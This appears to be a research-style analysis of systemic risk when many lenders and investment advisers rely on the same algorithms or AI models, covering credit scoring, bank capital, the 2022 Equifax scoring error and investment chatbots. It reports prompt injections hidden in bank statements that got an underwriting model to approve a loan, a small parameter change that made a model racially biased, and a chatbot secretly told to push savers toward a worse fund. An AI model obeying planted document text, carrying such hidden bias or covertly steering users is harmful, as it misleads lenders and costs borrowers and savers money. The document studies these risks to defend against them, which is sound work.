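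*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each firm chooses its advice for itself, the firms together lose at most half of the best attainable total. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided the advice is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong order.

Manipulation could break that condition. If the right order is only half as likely as the wrong one, the guaranteed limit rises from 2 to 5, and if it is a tenth as likely, the limit rises to 101. These figures are upper limits, not predictions, and Kleinberg and colleagues call their example of a very large loss unrealistic. But the theorem also assumes that firms know how good their advice tends to be when they choose it, and victims of a hidden attack wouldn't know this.

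### The case for monoculture

Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that many of the usual complaints about it fail, especially the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out.

Even if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person rejected by one will not necessarily be rejected by all, as the complaint assumes. Once the first employer has hired its top-ranked candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people go without work whether employers share an algorithm or use different ones. For example, with three candidates, two jobs and every ranking equally likely, a given candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out either way. This happens in 2 of the 6 possible orders with one shared ranking, and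 in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders with two separate rankings.

A subtler complaint is that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a particular group than ninety algorithms are to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but reject the conclusion, because a whole group can miss out under ninety algorithms even if none of them ranks it at the bottom. For example, a person can rank second on every list and still get no job if each employer has a different favourite.

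They also argue that a single algorithm is easier to inspect. The outcome follows directly from one ranking, so an investigator can check that ranking for discrimination. With many algorithms, the result also depends on how they interact and on which employer hires first.

Hedden and Raghavan's most constructive argument concerns ensembles, which combine several algorithms into one. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, whose true values each firm could estimate only with some error. The firms together hired better people when each used its own estimates than when all relied on one equally noisy set. They did best when all of them used the average of everyone's estimates, because the shared system then contained all the information that had been scattered among the firms. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building such a system may be impractical, since someone would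 have to collect all the different data.

Competition limits the damage too, since a firm can profit by hiring good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks. A simulated job market by Kim and colleagues gives the defence some support. Firms made better hires when each used one of the newest language models than when they used a random mixture, because the newest models were more accurate, even though they tended to make similar errors.

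The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a single algorithm may explore too little. If it wrongly rates an option as poor, nobody tries that option or discovers the mistake. In their simulations, separate algorithms do learn more, although an ensemble again makes up most or all of the difference. Lending seems especially exposed to this problem, because a lender can find out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan.

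### From hiring to lending

Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument about exclusion to credit. They say a shared algorithm should change who gets loans but not how many people do, because, to a first approximation, lenders have a certain amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

Hiring is a weak approximation of lending in the respect that matters most for systemic risk. An employer usually needs to fill a vacancy even if all the applicants look disappointing, so only the order of the candidates matters. A lender that distrusts its applicants can buy government bonds instead, so their estimated probability of default matters as well.

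In the earlier scoring example, the first applicant had a default probability of 4.7%. If someone adds 0.7 to every applicant's total s, that probability rises to 9.1%, above the lender's 8% cut-off, and the lender refuses a borrower it would have accepted. An employer using the scores would still hire the same people, because the ranking does not change.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would exclude more people if cut-offs were fixed, but they object that assuming fixed cut-offs means assuming that separate algorithms create more jobs. That objection is fair for employment, but separate algorithms could produce more loans. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses a sound borrower 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they use the same model and cut-off, the chance is one in ten.

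Independent errors also have a drawback. If each lender wrongly accepts an unsound borrower 10% of the time, someone who applies to all five has a 41% chance of getting a loan from at least one, compared with 10% if the lenders share a model. Separate models therefore protect sound borrowers from being refused by every lender but also lead to more bad loans, and a supervisor would have to weigh these effects.

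Kim and colleagues also simulated the interview stage of hiring, which resembles lending more closely than their simulated job market does because several firms can interview the same person. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not an error rate, but it does show that applying to more institutions helps much less when their models rank applicants similarly.

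Competition would eventually correct a shared mistake in lending, because a bank that saw sound borrowers going without credit could profit by lending to them. But the bank would first need evidence that the common score was wrong, and repayment records take months or years to build up. The shortage of credit could cause damage during that time.

### From accident to attack

Hedden and Raghavan discuss applicants who game an algorithm to improve their own scores, but not someone who alters the algorithm itself. Their point about inspection still partly applies to such an attack, because investigators would have one system to examine and one repair would fix it for everyone. But investigators need access to the system, which often belongs to a supplier, and a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests.

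An ensemble, which averages several models, protects a single lender better than it protects a whole market. Suppose that ten lenders each use their own model, and an attacker adds a bias b to one model's estimates. Borrowers whom that lender wrongly refuses can try the other nine. If all ten lenders instead use the average of the ten models, the same attack moves every lender's estimates by b/10. The average shift across the market is b/10 in both cases. Each lender now wrongly refuses fewer borrowers than the attacked lender did in the first case, but those borrowers have no other lender to try. An attacker who reaches the software that combines the models can move every estimate by the full b.

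How the models are combined also matters. Hedden and Raghavan show that an ensemble can perform very well by giving each candidate the highest score that any of its algorithms assigns. That rule would be dangerous under attack, because corrupting one algorithm would get a chosen company approved everywhere. Taking the median score would resist a small number of corrupted algorithms much better.

An attacker can look for inputs that fool several models at once, whereas a researcher measuring the average correlation between models tries to choose cases at random. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Two models could have a correlation of 0.12 on ordinary tasks and still both accept the same cleverly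 forged announcement. The attacker needs to find only one such input, so a low average correlation is limited reassurance.

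## How would it spread through credit decisions?

Anyone who alters a borrower's estimated chance of default can change the lender's decision, the price of the loan and the credit limit.

### From score to loan

Most people see this estimate in the form of a credit score. The best-known American scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk. Scoring companies often design the scale so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that number is 20. The applicant in the earlier example had an estimated default probability of 4.7%, and the lender refused everyone above 8%. A fault that took 10 points off the score would raise the estimate to 6.6%, and the applicant would still get the loan but may pay more for it. A fault that took off 25 points would raise the estimate to 10.6%, and the lender would refuse the loan.

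The price has to cover the cost of the lender's own money and the losses on people who don't repay. Take a one-year loan from a lender that pays 5% for its funds and recovers half the amount lent when a borrower defaults. If p is the default probability, the lender breaks even at the interest rate r that satisfies

(1 − p)(1 + r) + 0.5p = 1.05

The interest rate r is 6.7% for a borrower with a 3% risk of default and 18.8% for one with a 20% risk. A lender that charges the riskier borrower 6.7% will fall short by an average of about $960 on a $10,000 loan. An inflated score can also raise the credit limit, which lets a weak borrower owe more before defaulting.

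### Consumers, small firms and large companies

American consumer scoring is highly concentrated. Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, keeps scores on more than 200 million people and delivered over 2.8 billion credit files to lenders in 2021, according to a letter from three members of Congress (U.S. Senate, 2022). Each bureau has its own records, but lenders commonly ask all three for scores calculated with formulas from one company, FICO. While a fault in one bureau's records or computers affects that bureau's clients, a fault in a FICO formula could affect clients of all three.

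Language models rarely produce these scores. Gradient-boosted trees and combinations of them dominate tests of credit scoring, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026). *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) says that language models usually do worse than established methods on tabular data. But mortgage underwriters also have to check applicants' claims against bank statements and other documents. *MortarBench* (2026) reports that American mortgage firms have recently begun using language-model agents for this work, without a standard test of how well the agents do it.

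No single score dominates small-business lending in the same way. A lender typically weighs the firm's accounts, its bank statements, and often the owner's personal credit score, so a fault in consumer scoring can affect business loans. Language models are useful here because much of the evidence is text. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a prototype that reads financial reports to help underwriters decide on small-business loans. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reports that many banks are deploying agents in loan processing and underwriting. Small-business lending could become more concentrated if lenders that used to have their own methods start to rent the same few models.

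Large companies get two kinds of rating. Banks assign their own internal ratings, which differ from bank to bank, while investors who buy company bonds rely on public ratings. S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue well over 90% of the public ratings in the United States. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on language models in this area, many of them about extracting signs of credit risk from analysts' reports and company disclosures. Actual use looks more modest than the research. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype, built by researchers at Erste Bank in Austria, that checks corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policies. Corrupting such a checker would not change the borrower's estimated default probability, but it could hide that a loan broke the bank's rules.

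### Inflated scores and bank capital

Suppose that ten lenders each make 100,000 loans of $10,000, which gives each a loan book of $1 billion, and that 3% of borrowers normally default. Someone tampers with a scoring service that all ten use. As a result, bad loans with a default rate of 20% replace 2% of the good ones. The number of extra defaults at each lender is

100,000 × 2% × (20% − 3%) = 340

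The loss comes to $3.4 million per lender, or 0.34% of the loan book, before recoveries, and $34 million for all ten lenders. If the lenders recover half, the loss falls to 0.17% of the book. A lender that earns 1% a year on its loans would then lose about a sixth of a year's profit.

To threaten the banks themselves, the losses would have to eat through their capital, the money that shareholders lose before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Suppose each bank has capital equal to 12% of its loans and runs into serious trouble with its supervisors at 7% (the international minimum of 4.5% plus a standard buffer of 2.5%). It can then lose 5% of its book. The share of loans that would have to be bad is

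share = 5% / [(default rate on the bad loans − 3%) × fraction lost on each default]

| Default rate on the bad loans | Fraction lost on each default | Share of the book that would have to be bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | half | 59% |
| 20% | all | 29% |
| 50% | half | 21% |
| 100% | all | 5% |

These figures are rough because real requirements apply to risk-weighted assets, a bank's profits would absorb some losses first, and most banks hold many assets besides consumer loans. Still, the 2% in the example is far from any of the figures in the first three rows.

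The last row describes organised fraud, in which nobody means to repay. It would take more than 5,000 false borrowers at each of the ten lenders, and corrupting the score would not supply them. Merely raising everyone's score would admit people just below the old cut-off, whose default rate would probably be well under 20%.

The damage would also build slowly, because tampering mostly affects new loans. If loans last three years, lenders replace about a thirty-sixth of the book each month. Filling 59% of it with bad loans would mean corrupting every new loan for 21 months. Lenders commonly count a loan as in default after 90 days of missed payments, so the first bad loans would show up after about four months, and lenders watch for a rise in early defaults. Until then, though, business would look unusually good. The bank would approve more loans and, since it sets provisions from the same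 estimates, put too little aside for losses.

Discovering the manipulation might do more harm than the defaults it caused. A bank that learned its scores had been wrong for half a year wouldn't know which of its loans were bad, and it might stop automatic approvals until it found out. If ten banks did that in the same week, the manipulation would have led to a shortage of credit. This is an inference, with no close precedent in consumer lending.

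### Depressed scores

When tampering lowers scores, the lender loses only the profit on loans it doesn't make, and borrowers bear most of the cost. If all ten lenders turn away sound borrowers worth 2% of their books, they withhold $200 million of credit. That is about six times the $34 million in the first case, although withheld credit isn't a loss in the same sense as a default. The effect on borrowers is immediate, and applying to another of the ten lenders wouldn't help them, as in the shared failures that Cohen and colleagues describe.

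Depressed scores also leave less evidence than inflated ones. An inflated score eventually produces a default that someone will investigate, whereas a wrongly refused borrower disappears from the lender's records. The lender might notice a fall in its approval rate, but riskier applicants could also cause that, and would be the natural explanation in a downturn.

### The Equifax error of 2022

A shared scoring fault of this kind occurred by accident in the United States in 2022. On March 17, Equifax put test code on a live server that calculates credit scores, and some calculations began using a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement between Equifax and the US regulator for consumer finance. Scoring formulas depend on how long ago things happened, so if the fixed date were two years old, a payment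 missed five years ago would look only three years old.

The regulator says the error ended on April 8, while Equifax (2022) says it fixed the problem on April 6. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax reported that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more. Its figure is higher, probably because it includes scores that were too high.

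Equifax told Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, that about 12% of the scores released in those weeks might be incorrect, according to a Freddie Mac alert cited in KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. At one big bank, 18% of applicants had wrong scores, which were off by an average of 8 points, according to press reports cited in the letter from Congress. Money's *Credit Score Snafu* names JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally among the lenders that reportedly received the wrong scores.

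Equifax reportedly began warning lenders in May, weeks after the repair. Lenders then tried to reprice loans or let rejected applicants reapply. Interest rates had been rising, so a borrower who reapplied could still pay more than they would have with a correct score the first time. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that dozens of lenders and insurers compensated customers and that Equifax reimbursed them. Equifax also paid $725,000 to settle with New York, where it estimated that the error had lowered about 76,000 people's scores. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024) gives an estimate of 51,000 people for that state.

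The number of changed decisions is less certain. The regulator says thousands of people may have been offered worse terms, while Equifax says only a small number of those whose scores shifted may have received a different decision. The published figures are for wrong scores, and nobody seems to have published a count of wrong refusals. Even if lenders had refused a $10,000 loan to each of the 139,000 people with the largest errors, the missing credit would have been $1.39 billion, about 0.03% of what American households then owed on debts other than mortgages.

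The Equifax error lasted about three weeks, left most scores unchanged and did no visible damage to the financial system. It is still the best evidence that one company's fault can reach many lenders while they all keep operating. An attacker would choose the direction and size of the error and try to make it last. Making it last may be the hardest part, because with three-year loans, a three-week fault could affect only about 2% of a lender's loan book even if it corrupted every new loan.

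### Shared ratings before 2008

The failure of mortgage-security ratings before 2008 is an example of a shared error that lasted for years. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold the right to the payments in layers. The bottom layers took the first losses, so the top layer lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. The rating agencies gave most top layers triple-A, their highest grade.

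That grade depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. Take a made-up pool of ten mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, whose top layer loses money if four or more default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 1.3%. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-five chance of a housing slump, and that each borrower's chance of default is 30% in a slump and 5% otherwise. Each mortgage still has a 10% chance of default overall, but the top layer's risk of loss rises to 7.1%, so an agency that assumed independence would badly underestimate that risk even if it judged every borrower correctly.

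The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. Moody's rating models were one cause. In addition, issuers paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency, and many loan files overstated borrowers' incomes.

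Regulation helped spread the error. Under a 2001 American rule, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities with one of the top two grades. A bank holding securities that were wrongly given those grades therefore needed less capital to absorb the losses. Banks, insurers and pension funds in many countries bought the same securities, relying on the same few agencies' opinions, and they all discovered the mistake at the same time when house prices fell.

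A smaller case from the same years is closer to tampered software. In early 2007 a Moody's analyst found that a coding error had raised the ratings of certain complex debt securities by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale. According to a 2010 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a Moody's committee decided not to correct the ratings, partly out of concern for the firm's reputation. The owner of a shared model may likewise have reasons not to disclose a fault.

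### The investment-grade line

Across most of the rating scale, one notch makes a small difference to a company's borrowing costs. The exception is the step from BBB− to BB+ (Baa3 to Ba1 in Moody's notation), where a bond falls from investment grade to junk.

Many investors have to react to that step whatever they think of the company. Some pension and bond funds have rules against holding junk. Funds that track an investment-grade index sell a bond when it leaves the index. Insurers can keep the bond but must hold more capital against it. In the early 2000s, American life insurers needed capital of about 1.3% against a bond in the lowest investment-grade class and 4.6% against one in the class below. *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2011) found that insurers under more regulatory pressure were more likely to sell downgraded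 bonds. The bonds most exposed to such selling fell in price and later recovered, which suggests that the sales had pushed them below their value.

A manipulated rating would do most harm at the boundary between investment grade and junk, where a one-notch error could force sales that a three-notch error higher up the scale would not. But ratings are hard to manipulate in large numbers, because committees of analysts assign them and a company would object to a wrong downgrade. An attacker would more plausibly target the documents the analysts read, one company at a time.

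### Experiments on credit models

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested how far applicants can fool statistical scoring models by misstating facts. The study used nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American company that connected borrowers with investors. The researchers trained three kinds of model to predict default, then altered only details that an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as income and existing debts.

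Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan as safer than a randomly chosen default, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For logistic regression, the attacks designed to make borrowers look safe lowered accuracy from 0.904 to 0.862. The number of applicants predicted to default fell from 17,232 to 15,947, out of about 62,600. This means a net shift of about 2% of all applicants from the risky group to the safe one, which happens to match the share in the loan-book example. Only 54% of the loans in the original risky group had defaulted, so some of the people who moved were good borrowers.

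Niewzwaag and colleagues call the damage moderate, and the test favored the attacker. The method requires full knowledge of the model and could change each input by up to a tenth of its range in the data, which for income may be a very large misstatement. Random corruption instead increased the number of predicted defaults in all three models. Accidental damage to data may therefore tend to shut borrowers out, while getting bad loans approved takes deliberate effort.

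Documents can also mislead the language models that read them. *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026) tested 16 models as loan underwriters against 53 prompt injections. One injection was tiny white text on the white background of a bank statement, which claimed that the applicant's credit score of 520 was a reporting error and should be 740. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated 740 as the correct score and recommended approval.

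On average, the models resisted 93.2% of attacks, so about 7% succeeded. Five models resisted every attack, while the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, resisted only 72.7%. Marking outside documents as untrusted raised the average to 97.7%. Taktile, which employs the researchers, sells underwriting software and the marking method they tested, so they had a commercial interest in that result. The attacks that were hardest to stop contained no instructions. One used information injection, in the form of a forged report with a reassuring explanation for each of the applicant's problems, which might fool a person too.

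Roelofs and colleagues also estimate the cost for a lender that handles 50,000 applications a year, with an average loan of $250,000. If attacks reversed the decision on 1% of applications, the lender would lose between $8 million and $20 million a year. At a 7% success rate, about one application in seven would have to contain an attack to reverse that many decisions, or about one in 27 with the weakest model. Applicants acting separately are unlikely to reach either rate, though a trick that worked on a widely used underwriting product could spread quickly among dishonest applicants.

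Models showed a similar pattern of resistance in experiments outside lending. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in papers that AI systems were grading. Over about 40,000 trials, the instructions had a negligible effect on most of the leading models, but older and smaller models were highly susceptible. A lender that picks a small model to save money may therefore be less protected against hidden instructions.

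Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity, studied tampering with the model itself. They gave open-weight language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The decisions showed no bias, but the researchers could make a model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 added parameters in a single layer. The main model they studied has about 12 billion parameters. A lender that had checked the original model for fairness would not detect such a change unless it also tested the altered version.

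Some language models react to details that have nothing to do with repayment, even when nobody has tampered with the models. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model rejected an application full of grammatical errors and approved one with the same finances in flawless English. The quoted reasoning covered credit scores and debts but not grammar.

There is still little evidence about the systemic risk. These experiments test one model at a time, mostly on old or invented applications, and none follows a corrupted score through several lenders to see how many loans change. Zeng and colleagues point out that private financial data make such research hard to reproduce. The experiments show that a model can be fooled, but the claim that many lenders would then approve the wrong people is still an inference.

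### What slows the damage

Checking an applicant's income against payslips, tax records or bank data blocks the simplest lies, including many of those in the Lending Club experiment. This check is routine for mortgages but less so for small unsecured loans. It is weaker if a language model reads the documents, since a bank statement can itself be written to manipulate the model. It also can't catch a fault in the score itself, because in that case the reported income is correct.

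American borrowers can dispute errors in their credit files, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Equifax's process was almost entirely automated and that, in the vast majority of cases, Equifax accepted without review the answer from the company that had supplied the disputed information. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings. Disputes would have done little to fix the 2022 scoring error, because the underlying files were correct. In March 2022, a separate software fault at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code in April but kept removing duplicates until at least November.

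Human review helps most when the reviewer has independent evidence, but a loan officer who sees only the score and a written explanation of it has very little. In one worked case in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a language model's explanation of a credit score reversed the evidence in three of the four statements that could be checked. Lenders also tend to send only doubtful cases to human reviewers. The small-business prototype described above would accept the model's answer when its measured uncertainty was low, but a manipulated model can give wrong answers with low uncertainty, and those would never reach a reviewer.

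Staff also need to be able to switch off a faulty model. In a survey of 230 US banking professionals reported by American Banker, 34% said that switching off models was the area of AI risk for which their bank was least prepared, and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker added these figures together and reported in its headline that 72% of banks lack such measures, but a bank may have some measures in place even in the area where it is least prepared.

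Using several scores limits the spread more dependably. American mortgage lenders have commonly obtained a score from each of the three credit bureaus and used the middle one. If the scores are 690, 700 and 710 and a fault takes 25 points off the second, the middle score falls by only 10. If the fault hits the lowest score, the middle one doesn't change. Some large bond indices likewise use the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so one wrong downgrade often won't push a bond out. The method fails if all the scores share a faulty formula, and it doesn't protect the many credit-card and car loans that depend on a single score.

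Slow repricing gives lenders time to catch an error, because a fixed-rate loan made before the fault keeps its terms. It also means that a borrower who took an overpriced five-year loan in March 2022 would go on overpaying until the lender corrected it. Credit card limits can change faster, because a bank can cut them for existing customers as soon as their scores fall. A fault that lowered scores could therefore take credit away from people who hadn't applied for anything.

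## How would it spread through retail investment advice?

Savers can ignore investment advice, whereas a lender's rules turn a credit score directly into a decision. The spread of manipulated advice among savers is therefore limited by how many of them ask AI systems what to buy and then buy what the systems recommend.

### Robo-advisers, brokers' assistants and chatbots

A robo-adviser asks customers about their goals and willingness to take risks, uses the answers to build a portfolio, and often manages it from then on. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, distinguish these services from advice-only systems, which leave customers to act on the recommendations themselves. Someone who altered a robo-adviser's allocation rules could move every customer's money without persuading anyone. But robo-advisers typically choose from a short menu of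 funds, which leaves little room to steer money into a particular share.

Banks and brokers also offer assistants that work alongside a customer's account. Bank of America's Erica had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025. It selects its replies from a predefined set, so text planted on the web can't change them. Newer assistants are more open. Scalable Capital, a German bank and broker, lets customers trade, analyse their portfolios and set up savings plans through Claude or ChatGPT, according to Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*. Mills notes that the American platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents, which can trade.

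A general chatbot usually bases its advice only on what the user tells it and what it finds online, so it is more exposed to planted text than a robo-adviser. A single chatbot can also serve savers in many countries. It may run on the same model as a broker's assistant, as in Scalable Capital's case, so someone who checks one against the other may be consulting the same model twice.

### From trust to trades

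In an April 2026 survey of 5,026 British bank customers for Mills, about 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. One in five said they would probably or definitely use an AI that acted by itself within goals they had set. Only 9% of British adults get traditional financial advice in a given year, so chatbots could reach more people than advisers do without being very popular.

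Use was lower than trust. Of the respondents who did any personal finance task, 16% had used AI to help, mainly to explain or compare things. Among those who reviewed investments, 20% had used it.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. Greubel and colleagues cite one of 836 British retail investors, 54% of whom had used AI to look up investment information. That survey covered only investors, which probably explains much of the difference. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reports that 55% of 1,000 adults had used AI platforms for financial guidance in the past year, and that users had invested an average of about £2,350. This result is harder to reconcile with the Mills survey, which is the safer guide to the whole population because its sample was larger and nationally representative.

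Younger investors appear more trusting. The FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering them. Panayi reports in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* that 56% trusted AI tools and 38% thought it fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output. Yet 86% of respondents understood the importance of checking the sources an AI tool refers to, according to FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA*. At least 24% must have held both of the last two views, so it is hard to predict from such answers how people will invest.

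Trading records are better evidence. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studies an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. It links each investor's questions and the assistant's answers to the trades that followed. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), an account of the research by Baldinger's supervisor, reports that investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some of them would have bought the same thing anyway, so the share of answers that caused a purchase must be smaller.

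A change the platform made in December 2025 provides better evidence of cause and effect. The platform rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every question, to encourage the model to recommend specific investments. It withdrew the change in January. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying something rose from 18% to 33%, then dropped to 6%. The share of customers' purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8.

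One edit to a shared set of instructions changed what people bought with real money. Nobody was attacking the platform, and buying more funds was probably good for most of its customers. This is the closest thing to a field measurement of the third condition for systemic risk, that money moves when an output changes. However, it comes from a single platform, whose customers had chosen to connect their accounts.

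A human intermediary may not make customers less likely to follow manipulated AI advice. In experiments with one of Germany's largest savings banks, described by HEC Paris, customers followed AI advice more closely when a banker acted as gatekeeper than when it came from the AI alone. The researchers attribute this to the comfort of having a person involved. If the banker missed a manipulated recommendation, that comfort would make customers more likely to follow it.

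### What chatbots recommend when nobody interferes

For *Biased echoes*, a study in PLOS ONE, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000 for imaginary investors aged 15, 30 or 50 with low, medium or high risk tolerance. They put each combination to each chatbot ten times, 270 requests in all, and compared the suggested portfolios with a cheap global share fund.

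The chatbots' portfolios were worse on all five risks measured. They put more money into American companies and into a few industries, favoured investments that had recently done well, relied more on active stock-picking, and cost more in fees. Asking the models to avoid these biases helped only partly.

The ChatGPT model in the study was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The benchmark was also hard to match, since a fund that owns the whole world's stock market is less concentrated than nearly any other portfolio. A portfolio can be worse than that fund and still better than what the investor would otherwise have bought.

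Baldinger compared investors who used the assistant with their own earlier behaviour and with investors who hadn't yet started using it. After they started, the share of their new purchases going into index funds, which hold a whole market instead of selected shares, rose by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta describes this increase as about 23% of the earlier level, which implies a rise from roughly 33% to 41%.

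Baldinger also estimated return loss, the expected return that an investor gives up through poor diversification:

return loss = expected return of a well-diversified portfolio with the same risk − expected return of the investor's portfolio

Suppose someone holds five stocks with an expected return of 6.5% a year, while a diversified portfolio with the same risk has an expected return of 8%. The return loss is the difference, 1.5 percentage points or 150 basis points. Adopting the assistant reduced investors' return loss by 43 basis points on average, or $430 a year on a portfolio of $100,000. For the least diversified investors, the reduction was 101 basis points. These are gains in expected return, and they could easily go unnoticed in a few years of actual results.

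### Why the results differ

Winder and colleagues disagree with Baldinger partly because the questions were worded differently. Winder and colleagues asked for a table of named products with ticker symbols and amounts, which makes a list of shares a likely answer. Investors on Baldinger's platform asked whatever they liked, and when they named no particular share, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds.

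Newer models still pick shares badly when people ask them which to buy. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several language models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tracked the results for nearly a year. The portfolios were undiversified, favoured large companies whose shares had been rising, and earned no statistically significant extra return. Above all, the models recommended companies according to how much media attention they received.

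In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) gave 64 investor profiles to 32 models and judged the advice generally suitable. Larger models tailored their portfolios to the investor more than smaller ones did. A broker that uses a small model may therefore give more customers the same advice.

Access to the customer's account seems to make advice more persuasive. Gupta reports that investors were more likely to act on answers that mentioned their own holdings, while other personal details made no detectable difference. A manipulated assistant inside a brokerage account could therefore be harder to resist than a manipulated public chatbot, because it could present a bad purchase as a fix for a real weakness in the customer's portfolio.

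### The same few products

In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how heavily models concentrate their recommendations on a few products. They put 16,200 prompts to seven models, five times each, covering shares, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios. They calculated a Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends every product equally often and approaches 1 if almost all its recommendations go to a few products. For example, if a model names one share 901 times and 99 others once each, the index is 0.89.

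The average across the seven models was 0.95 for the amounts invested in shares. The models tended to favour Apple and Microsoft, and prompts designed to remove the bias did not eliminate it. Gemini 1.5 Flash named only 12 mutual funds in the whole experiment.

The index somewhat exaggerates the problem. Equal treatment is an odd standard for shares, since even a fund that tracks the whole market puts far more into Apple than into a small manufacturer. A model can also raise its score by mentioning many obscure companies once. But overlap between the models' recommendations matters for systemic risk whatever the right standard is, because customers of rival companies may end up buying the same investments.

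Recommendations remain concentrated even when the advice is good. On Baldinger's platform, 54% of the assistant's recommendations were for a single Vanguard fund that tracks the American stock market. Gupta suspects that the preference comes from Reddit, where Vanguard's funds have a large following. If so, Reddit users have already influenced where other people's savings go, without trying to manipulate anything.

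The finding about media attention suggests that someone could try to get models to recommend a company by manufacturing coverage of it. Carlin and colleagues did not test this. It would be expensive for a general question about what to buy, because the planted stories would have to compete with the extensive coverage of large companies such as Apple. It should be much easier for a narrow question, such as which small lithium miners look promising, because the model may find only a few articles.

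### A chatbot with a hidden preference

Greubel and colleagues tested what happens when someone gives a chatbot a hidden aim. Participants had to choose between two providers of the same imaginary index fund. One charged a small commission on every contribution and took 9% of the final pot. The other charged three times the commission and took 3%. If x is the contribution, b the commission, a the final charge and G the growth of the index, the saver gets

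(x − b)(1 − a) × G

G is the same for both providers, so market performance doesn't affect which one is better. With a made-up commission of £1, someone who contributes £20 keeps £17.29 with the first provider and £16.49 with the second, before any growth. Someone who contributes £50 keeps £44.59 with the first and £45.59 with the second. The two providers are equal at a contribution of about £33.

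Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that, without advice, 64% of participants chose the better provider. The share was 87% with a chatbot instructed to promote the better provider subtly, and 34% when the chatbot was instructed to promote the worse one. The model, GPT-5 mini, could identify the better provider and did so in 99% of 1,000 neutral test runs.

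In another version, telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not protect them. When the chatbot pushed the worse fund, 35% chose the better one, compared with 49% of those advised by humans on commission. Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the chatbot's more persuasive arguments, but they had GPT-5 mini rate the conversations, and a model may well give higher ratings to writing in its own style.

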